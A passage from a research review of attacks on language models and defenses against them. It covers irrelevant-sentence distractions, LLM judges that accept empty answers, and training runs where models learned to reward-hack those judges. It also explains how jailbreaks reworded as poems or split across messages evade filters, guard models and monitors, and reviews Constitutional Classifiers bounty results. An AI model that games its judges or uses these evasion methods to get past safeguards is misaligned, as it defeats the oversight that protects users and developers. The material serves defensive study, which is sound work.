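Only the cat sentence is plainly irrelevant. The suggested value is a false hint, and the savings advice can look like part of a problem about money. In one example, a woman spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns back the cost in ten months. Her monthly revenue must be $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. With the advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which is the right figure if she saves 20% of her profit and pays back the cost from the rest:

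$$\frac{2500}{0.8} + 1500 = 4625.$$

V3 may therefore have read the advice as a condition of the problem, as some students would.

### A threefold increase from a low base

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three sentences on 225 new problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without them. With them, R1 got 4.5% of problems wrong, counting a problem if any of the three sentences led to an error. The relative and absolute increases are

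$$\frac{4.5\%}{1.5\%} = 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4.5\% - 1.5\% = 3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

In 1,000 problems, R1 would make 45 mistakes instead of 15. That is an increase of 200%, although the paper's abstract reports more than 300% and The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeats the 300% figure.

Even the threefold figure may be too high, because three sentences give R1 three chances to fail, like the repeated tries with past-tense requests. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single run, three independent runs with no added text would include at least one error

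$$1 - 0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of the time. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the true figure would be lower, but Rajeev and colleagues don't make clear whether their baseline had the same number of chances.

The results for single sentences avoid this problem. The false hint doubled R1's error rate, from about three wrong answers in 225 to about seven, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The cat sentence had no effect on R1 (a factor of 1.0) and multiplied the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by 1.24. These figures don't match the abstract's statement that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

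The added sentences may have had a larger effect on the length of the answers, and longer answers cost more. With an added sentence, R1's answer was more than twice as long as its original answer in 16% of cases, compared with 33% for the smaller model, 10% for OpenAI's o1 and 6% for o3-mini. These figures don't control for the normal variation in length between a model's answers to the same problem. In one case R1's answer grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. R1 reached a contradiction, cited the problem's suggestion of a value around 175, and gave 175 as its answer.

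### Distraction in later models

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models with additions longer than a single sentence: an unrelated document, an unrelated chat, or text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a 2025 mathematics competition, one of the paper's 11 datasets.

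| Model | Nothing added | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so a loss of six points is about two problems. Across all 11 datasets, Lee and colleagues report losses of up to 80%. They averaged the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score. The 80% loss was for a small model whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its loss is about 45%.

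No one seems to have published a repeat of the cat experiment on the leading models of 2026. The most similar tests made changes other than adding an irrelevant sentence. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the format of mathematics problems. GPT-5.4's performance fell by only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while one open reasoning model's fell by 47%. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted a mathematical error into the steps that GPT-5.2 had to continue from, and the model's performance fell by 7%.

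Longer reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant facts to mathematics problems in Bengali. Models that reason at length lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, while ordinary models lost up to 41, but the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested typing errors instead and found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with its reasoning mode on than off. The best models of early 2026 resist some distractions well, and a fact about cats probably would not harm their accuracy much, but the evidence for that is indirect.

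### Nearly empty answers that judges accept

Developers often use a language model, called a judge, to mark other models' answers. The judge receives a question, the correct answer and a submitted answer, and outputs yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with ten submitted answers that had no content. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock openings, such as a heading that announces a thought process or a promise to solve the problem step by step.

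The table gives the judges' false-positive rates, meaning the percentage of worthless answers they marked correct. The figures are averages over the ten answers, except in the last column, which gives the highest rate for any one answer on any dataset.

| Judge | General subjects | Open-ended reasoning | Primary-school maths | Secondary-school maths | Competition maths | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
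| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers better than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it accepted far more empty answers. A test using only ordinary answers would therefore have favoured the more vulnerable judge.

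Zhao and colleagues also had judges reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts. This lowered the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### When the judge supplies training rewards

A judge that accepts a colon as an answer does little harm in a one-off exam, but it can ruin a model when used in training. Zhao and colleagues found the flaw when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, rewarding the model each time the judge marked its answer correct. The model stopped solving problems. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its outputs consisted of the same two-word heading, and the judge marked about 90% of its outputs correct. A model that can solve half its problems gets less reward for solving them than for writing the heading, so training pushes it towards the heading. This can happen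 without an attacker, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If the judge accepts a share $r_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $r_-$ of right ones, a right answer earns on average

$$J = 1 - r_+ - r_-$$

more than a wrong one. In one study, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. That leaves $J = 0.2$, so right answers still paid better, and the model reached 72% on a mathematics test instead of 76%.

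The formula assumes that a model can't influence which wrong answers the checker accepts. In another study, a checker always accepted answers containing a particular word, and the trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When including the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to do it, presumably because solving the problems earned more reward.

This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement in the field. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, but it has no dedicated test for exploitation of the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for exploitation and found it with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. The rewards from that judge rose sharply, while scores from a panel of stronger judges rose much less. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two scores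 stayed close together.

### Repairing the judges

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject stock openings submitted as answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step answers to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task without solving any of it. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary marking examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers overall and agreed with human markers about as well as the best judges in the study.

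Most of the improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on those examples alone, had an overall rate of 1.1%, against 12.6% for the untrained model. The extra 20,000 examples mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

None of the ten test answers appeared in the added training data, and the repair also worked for blanks and punctuation, which look nothing like the truncated sentences. But the test was not adaptive. Zhao and colleagues searched for new openings that fooled GPT-4o and found several, but they report no such search against the repaired judge. They also report no training run that used the repaired judge to give rewards, and such training could turn up other answers that fool it. The agents in *Gaia2* (2026) learned to fill their outputs with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted them, and the researchers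 stopped this by adding a check on style.

Another safeguard is to give the judge the correct answers to some of the questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model graded by a judge without answer keys eventually collapsed, with its accuracy falling while its reward kept rising. Supplying correct answers for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse.

### Possible explanations

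Both failures could come from shortcut features. A stock opening usually comes before a real solution, so a judge may have learned to associate it with correct answers. Nearly every sentence in a textbook problem matters, so a model may have learned to use them all, which would fit V3's answer about the shop. Neither study examined the original training data for these patterns. Training on counterexamples repaired the judges, and *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that training on problems with difficult irrelevant facts gave the most robust models. These results fit the shortcut explanation, but such training might also help if the cause were different.

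Another possibility is that added text uses up a model's limited attention or reasoning. Rajeev and colleagues did not test any mechanism. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B gave more attention to distracting text when it answered wrongly, but this is only a correlation, and a model that mistook the text for a clue would also attend to it more. They also found that models reasoned for longer, and did worse, when the added text was more similar to the question. Longer added text didn't lead to longer outputs. This suggests that the models were confused about what was relevant more than that they ran out of attention or reasoning.

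*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varied how much models reasoned about simple counting questions with irrelevant mathematics added. Three Claude models got worse with more reasoning, while o3 stayed nearly perfect throughout. This suggests that the Claude models didn't merely lack reasoning time. Too little reasoning time explains the judges' mistakes even less well, since a colon contains almost nothing that could distract them.

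Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the correct answer, without really assessing the submission. They tested this in part by removing the question from the judge's input. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on primary-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents this explanation as the root cause, which goes further than the evidence. If it were right, judges should accept empty answers most often on easy questions, which they can solve. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5-72B accepted far more on primary-school problems than on competition problems, but Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B accepted more on competition problems.

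## Why filters and anomaly detectors miss these inputs

A detector measures some property of an input, such as how surprising a text is or how many harmful words it contains. It can stop an attack reliably only if the attack needs that property to work. The table applies this test to the seven kinds of attack.

| Attack | How the input is ordinary | Property a detector might look for | Does the attack need it? |
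|---|---|---|---|
| Padded spam and malware | The added material is statistically typical | More signs of harm than of harmlessness | No, padding shifts the balance |
| Misread images | The picture looks harmless and people label it correctly | Traces of editing | No, some photographs are unaltered |
| Go | Every move is valid under the rules | Strange, weak moves | Known attacks have them, but so do beginners' games |
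| Poems and reworded requests | The text is fluent, and past-tense questions are statistically typical | Harmful words or a command | No, milder words and other grammar work |
| Split projects | Each message is harmless in apparent meaning and usually typical | A harmful request in one message | No, the harm is in the combination |
| Messages to AI agents | The text resembles normal office mail or market news | A command addressed to an AI | No, the text can address a person or give no command |
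| Irrelevant sentences | The text is harmless in apparent meaning | Harmful content | No, there isn't any |

### Perplexity and gibberish

Perplexity filters worked well against one early attack on chatbots. In 2023, researchers published an algorithm that searches for a suffix that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The suffixes were mostly gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated more than 1,400 of these attacks, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000 when measured with GPT-2.

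Some harmless prompts had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks, especially short prompts and those with code, mathematics or foreign words. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, since the suffix attacks were long and many of the harmless prompts with high perplexity were short. It caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a replication, found that most human-written jailbreaks had a perplexity between 20 and 60, much like normal text.

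Automated attacks can also produce readable text. On Gemini, Shi and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that generates unreadable strings but poorly against one that generates readable text. Carlini and Wagner had already found this problem with images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties the detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial images.

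### Guarantees for text

Some defenses for language models come with a mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee has conditions. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on gibberish suffixes being fragile. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut the attack success rate to below 1%. The defense makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and runs the model on all of them. It then judges whether each answer is harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority.

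The guarantee assumes that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. From this, Robey and colleagues calculate the probability $a$ that one altered copy gets a harmless answer. With $N$ copies, the defense succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% if $a$ is 0.8, but only 0.2% if $a$ is 0.1. Voting therefore makes the usual outcome for a single copy even more likely. A harmful poem with a few misspelled words is still the same request, so if the model answers the original, it will probably answer most of the copies too.

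Even suffix attacks rarely meet the condition exactly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success rate fell gradually, but not to zero, as more characters changed. One fitted curve gives a rate of about 10% after ten changes and levels off near 4%. The paper proposes a weaker guarantee that allows the attack to succeed on a small share of altered copies, and leaves changes to a prompt's meaning for future work.

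Another defense deletes the end of a prompt instead. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, remove the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. A safety filter $h$ checks the original and every shortened version, and the procedure $E$ flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. For a harmful request $P$ followed by a string $s$ of at most $d$ tokens,

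$$h(P)=1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad E(P+s)=1,$$

where 1 means "harmful". This holds for any string, fluent or not, because one of the shortened versions is exactly $P$. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92% of the harmful test requests, and the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts.

Deleting tokens works only if the filter can already detect the bare request and the attack consists of added text. If somebody rewrites the request as a poem, deleting tokens won't recover the bare request. The number of versions to check also rises steeply if the attacker can scatter the added tokens through the prompt. For a 100-token prompt with up to three scattered tokens, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions.

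Newer guarantees have similar limits. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called "certified semantic smoothing", but it guarantees safety only up to a certain number of changed tokens. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends guarantees to whole conversations and states that these cover small edits, not attacks that work through meaning. Guarantees also weaken as a conversation goes on. If each turn is guaranteed safe with probability 0.95, multiplying gives only $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ over ten turns. In one 20-turn example, Liu and colleagues' method roughly doubles the guaranteed probability, from 0.12 to 0.24.

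*Lumos* (2025) certifies a range for the share of randomly sampled prompts that a model handles safely. With 50 random jailbreaks for each test prompt, the range for Qwen3-4B was 79% to 100% for some prompts and 0% to 21% for others. The certificate can cover fluent attacks, but it describes an average, so it doesn't rule out the one working jailbreak that an attacker needs.

### An audit of six defenses

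In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defenses that check or alter a model's input. For each defense, they identified the property an attack must have for the defense to work. Before inspecting the data, they also fixed their predictions of what the results would look like if the attack lacked that property.

They then tested 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Repeated settings and longer conversations brought the total to 13,800 records. Llama Guard 3 labeled each attack as a success or failure, and three people checked a sample of the labels. The prompts were fluent, but not all were typical of what users write. The example printed in the paper is a long role-play with a cast of characters.

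The table gives attack success rates for single messages.

| Defense | What it assumes about the attack | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| Character noise and voting | It breaks when characters change | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erasing the end | It sits at the end of the prompt | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Masking words and filling them in | It doesn't survive the filling in | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
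| Rewriting the prompt | It doesn't survive a paraphrase | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | It is surprising text | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

The other four models refused every prompt when they had no defense, and their success rates stayed at or below 11% with one.

The failures largely matched the predictions. Erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt gave the same success rate, and all shortened versions of a given prompt got the same label. The masking defense hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in, but the most natural way to complete a role-play is to restore it. A faithful paraphrase also preserves a harmful request. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, which covered 600 conversations at five thresholds and included 346 successful attacks.

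Since the filter never fired, the success rates with it should match those with no defense. But Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11%, and Gemma 4's rose from 0% to 5%. The paper also mentions that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 records. If this heuristic blocked some prompts, that could explain Phi-4's fall but not Gemma 4's rise. Differences of this size therefore can't be attributed to a defense.

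This weakens the audit's claim that character noise made Phi-4 less safe by raising the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03 for this change, but they made 30 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so about one would reach that level by chance. Granite's drop from 56% to 28% with the masking defense is harder to dismiss, although 7% of the runs with that defense ended in errors.

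Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which the attacker had split up a harmful goal. They based it on the sequential monitors that read the whole conversation after each message. According to the audit, the published design doesn't specify how to combine the evidence from successive turns, so Pratap and colleagues chose a rule themselves, called CUSUM. If $l_i$ is the evidence of harm at turn $i$, with negative values for turns that look harmless, the running total is

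$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + l_i),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the four turns score −1, −1, −1 and 3. The total is then 0, 0, 0 and 3, which never reaches a threshold of 5. The rule is provably good at detecting an attack quickly, provided that the scores tend to be positive once the attack begins. When every turn of an attack looks harmless, they don't.

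The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks (12.11%) and in 15.1% of the other conversations. The audit counts the latter as false alarms, but some may have been justified warnings about attacks that failed.

The 12.11% applies to this version of the monitor and is little evidence about the original, which had a reported success rate of 93% on a different collection of split-up attacks. A keyword counter scored half of the conversations and a language model scored the rest, but the paper reports only the combined result. Pratap and colleagues also report no results for these conversations without the monitor, so the audit doesn't establish how many attacks the monitor prevented.

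### Monitors that respond to wording

A monitor that measured harmful intent would avoid many of these problems, because a person who wants harmful help can't remove the intent from the request. Guard models are supposed to come closer to measuring intent than perplexity filters do. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) tested whether guard models respond to intent or to how bluntly a request is worded.

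Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and used an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Language models wrote the new versions and checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample. The model Gemma 4 31B then received each version eight times. It gave at least one compliant answer to 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

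An indirect request may also be a milder one, which a model could reasonably answer, so Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original request. The model refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of these (86%).

Seven monitors also checked the requests. Four were guard models that read the text, and the other three, the linear probe, the attention probe and Latent Guard, read Gemma's internal activity. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The last column of the table shows how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a form that the model answered.

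| Monitor | Flagged, indirect requests the model refused | Flagged, indirect requests the model answered | Flagged, all blunt requests | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 76% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 99% | 259 |
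| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 87% | 261 |

A monitor adds protection only when it flags a request that the model it guards would have answered. All seven monitors were worse at flagging these requests than at flagging ones the model would have refused. Llama Guard 3 would score very well in a test on blunt requests, but the guarded model refuses nearly all of those anyway.

Klerings and colleagues had found that a score much like Latent Guard's detected harm about equally well in commands, questions and hypotheticals. This is compatible with Karne's result, because Klerings and colleagues changed the grammar of a request but left most of its wording explicit, while Karne made the wording less explicit. Replacing explicit words with milder ones also helped some poems get past refusal.

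To find out what a guard model responds to, Karne calculated the average difference in Qwen3Guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt versions of the same requests. Adding this difference to that activity while the guard read other indirect requests, without changing their text, raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. The difference calculated from *harmless* requests raised the share to 96%. This is good evidence that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm, although Karne ran this experiment on only one guard.

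Retraining helped, but each set of examples could teach a new shortcut:

- Training Qwen3Guard on all three versions of the harmful requests raised the share it caught, among new indirect requests that the model answered, from 24% to 98%. But the guard now flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording.
- Adding harmless requests in all three forms cut those false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. It also flagged 9% of harmless questions containing words such as "kill", up from 0.4%.
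- Karne then added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The false alarms on words such as "kill" hardly changed, and the guard lost all the improvement it had gained on outside tests. It had apparently learned that indirect wording means a request is safe.

The last result resembles that of PIDS-Bench, where extra training on difficult harmless texts removed false alarms on similar texts but not on most others. A final version, which included harmless requests with harmful-sounding words at every level of bluntness, halved the false alarms on such words to 4.8%, but was worse at catching persuasively worded requests than the version without them.

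Karne repeated the main comparison on a second model, Qwen3-32B. All the requests were single messages in English, and nobody had adapted them to a particular monitor.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It raises

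$$0.9 \times 100 = 90 \quad \text{true alarms and} \quad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999 \quad \text{false ones.}$$

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 11,000. Alon and Kamfonas cite the risk of alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many false alarms stop taking them seriously.

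The same calculation shows why detecting an attack's style isn't enough. If 1,000 of the million requests are poems, and ten of the 100 malicious requests are among them, a detector that recognises poems perfectly will flag ten harmful poems and 990 harmless ones. That means 99% of its alarms are false, and it still misses the 90 malicious requests written in prose.

The service could send all 10,089 flagged requests to a second detector with the same error rates instead of blocking them immediately. If the two detectors' mistakes were independent, the second would keep 81 of the true alarms and only about 100 of the false ones.

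Karne's results suggest that monitors' mistakes often aren't independent. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. Karne combined monitors to try to catch more attacks while keeping the total false-positive rate at 1%. The best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests. When the scores of two monitors were averaged, only one pair did better, missing 133. Combining all seven monitors resulted in 184 misses.

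### Detecting mistakes and correcting them

Detecting an attack may seem easier than answering correctly, since the detector only has to notice that something is wrong. With two possible answers, this isn't so. Take a classifier $f$ that labels pictures 0 for "bird" and 1 for "bicycle", and a detector that fires exactly when $f$ is wrong. Together they make a new classifier:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector stays silent,}\\ 1-f(x) & \text{if it fires.}\end{cases}$$

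Suppose every picture shows either a bird or a bicycle, a classifier $f$ labels each one, and a detector flags $f$'s mistakes. Switching $f$'s label whenever the detector flags a mistake gives a new classifier, $g$. If the detector is always right, $g$ is too, because a picture wrongly labeled "bird" must show a bicycle, and vice versa. If the detector is wrong about 1% of pictures, $g$ is wrong about the same 1%, however bad $f$ is. An accurate detector of mistakes is therefore at least as hard to build as an equally accurate classifier.

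The argument doesn't cover a detector that also rejects some pictures the classifier got right, since flipping those answers would create new mistakes. It also doesn't work with more than two classes, because knowing that "bird" is wrong doesn't reveal which other label is right. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a result that covers both cases for attacks that make small changes to the input.

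Suppose a system labels a normal picture $x$ correctly, and either labels correctly or rejects every picture within distance $e$ of it. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to $e/2$. Given an altered picture $x'$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the original system on $x'$ and uses the label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects $x'$, it searches for any picture $z$ within $e/2$ of $x'$ that the system accepts, and uses the label of $z$.

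The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within $e/2$ of $x'$ and the system accepts it. Whatever picture the search finds, its distance from $x$ is at most

$$\lVert z-x\rVert \leq \lVert z-x'\rVert + \lVert x'-x\rVert \leq \frac{e}{2}+\frac{e}{2} = e,$$

so the system labels it correctly.

The search could take impossibly long, so this isn't a practical way to build a classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. One detector's reported results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of a certain size, when the best known classifier reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of those detectors had not faced adaptive attacks, and researchers later broke several of them.

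Tramèr's proof shows that a detector robust to small changes would amount to a breakthrough in classification, unless unlimited computing time makes classification much easier, which he doubts. It doesn't rule out good detectors. The proof relies on a measure of distance between inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to poems, Go games or pictures that an attacker made from scratch.

### Filters that are faster than the model

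*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. This result has no distance limit.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that somebody can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One kind starts with a number $r$ and requires the solver to square it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

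$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \quad \text{where } n = p \times q \text{ for two secret prime numbers.}$$

For example, if $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, somebody who knows only 77 has to do all ten squarings, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's creator also knows the primes and can multiply $7-1$ by $11-1$ to get 60. The exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the creator can get the answer directly from $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use primes so large that no known method can find them from $n$ in a reasonable time.

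The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in innocent-looking text. A language model normally writes by using random numbers to choose among likely next words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the text looks like any other text from that model. The target model has enough time to recover both, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out.

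No fast test could distinguish such a prompt from a harmless one, so it would be statistically typical in a very strong sense. But Ball and colleagues had to construct a special target model that looks for hidden puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem doesn't show that filters must fail on the chatbots people use today. Ball and colleagues argue that it is still a warning, because weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have later led to real attacks.

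A similar result has been proved for filters that check a model's answers. It holds even for some filters that run longer than the model, but only where judging whether an answer is harmful is extremely hard. If harm is easy to recognise in the answer, such a filter is easy to build, whatever the prompt looked like.

The main theorem also doesn't apply to a prompt filter that has as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that developers would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and could use it in place of the model. They conclude that filters outside the model can't ensure safety on their own, which leaves methods that use the model's internal workings. Access to those workings isn't enough by itself, since the three monitors in Karne's study that read Gemma's internal activity each missed at least 259 of the 344 requests.

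## Defenses that do not depend on how an input looks

A harmful request written as a poem may look like any other poem, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful information. A defense can therefore check the answer as well as the request. It can also restrict what an AI agent is able to do, track an account's activity over time, or require the agent to ask a person before acting. Each approach stops some attacks that filters miss, but none covers all seven cases.

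### Reading the answer with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guard models that Anthropic trained from a written list of rules, called a constitution. For example, the rules allow explanations of how household chemicals behave but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each rule. Software then translates and paraphrases them and adds known jailbreak techniques, so the guard models learn to recognise the same content in many forms. When a new danger appears, developers can add a rule and generate new examples.

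One classifier checked the user's request. Another estimated, after every token of the model's answer, how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. The more successful attempts mostly reworded the questions until they seemed innocent, or produced very long answers that the automated grader scored higher because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers were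 much less useful than their scores suggest.

That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much to be practical. An improved version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, raised the model's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were against the prototype, not the improved version. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty programme, which paid people for breaking the system, had found one universal jailbreak.

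Further testing showed that reading questions and answers separately was a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers scattered the parts of a request through harmless material, or had the model answer in a code that looked harmless without the question. These methods also made the model less capable. In one test, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with another. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

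The successor therefore reads the answer together with the question. Doing this for all traffic took 50% more computation than the older design, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheap first check. A probe reads the internal activity that the model produces anyway while writing its answer. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,a + 0.45\,b,$$

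where $a$ is the probe's score and $b$ is the classifier's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemistry student's question scores 2 on the probe and −3 on the classifier. The total is −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the student gets an answer. The probe alone would have stopped it.

Karne found that monitors often miss the same requests, which limits the benefit of combining them. Here the probe and the classifier agreed less than two classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than either alone.

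The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the full detail.

| What the system checks | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Added computation, relative to first row | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer separately | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
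| Both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Both together, small classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Both together, probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is the clearest improvement. The evidence for better security is weaker because the counts are small. At the oldest version's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as 87% below the original 0.38%, but it is only about a third below the older design's 0.073% in the table.

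Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version that runs a small classifier first, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

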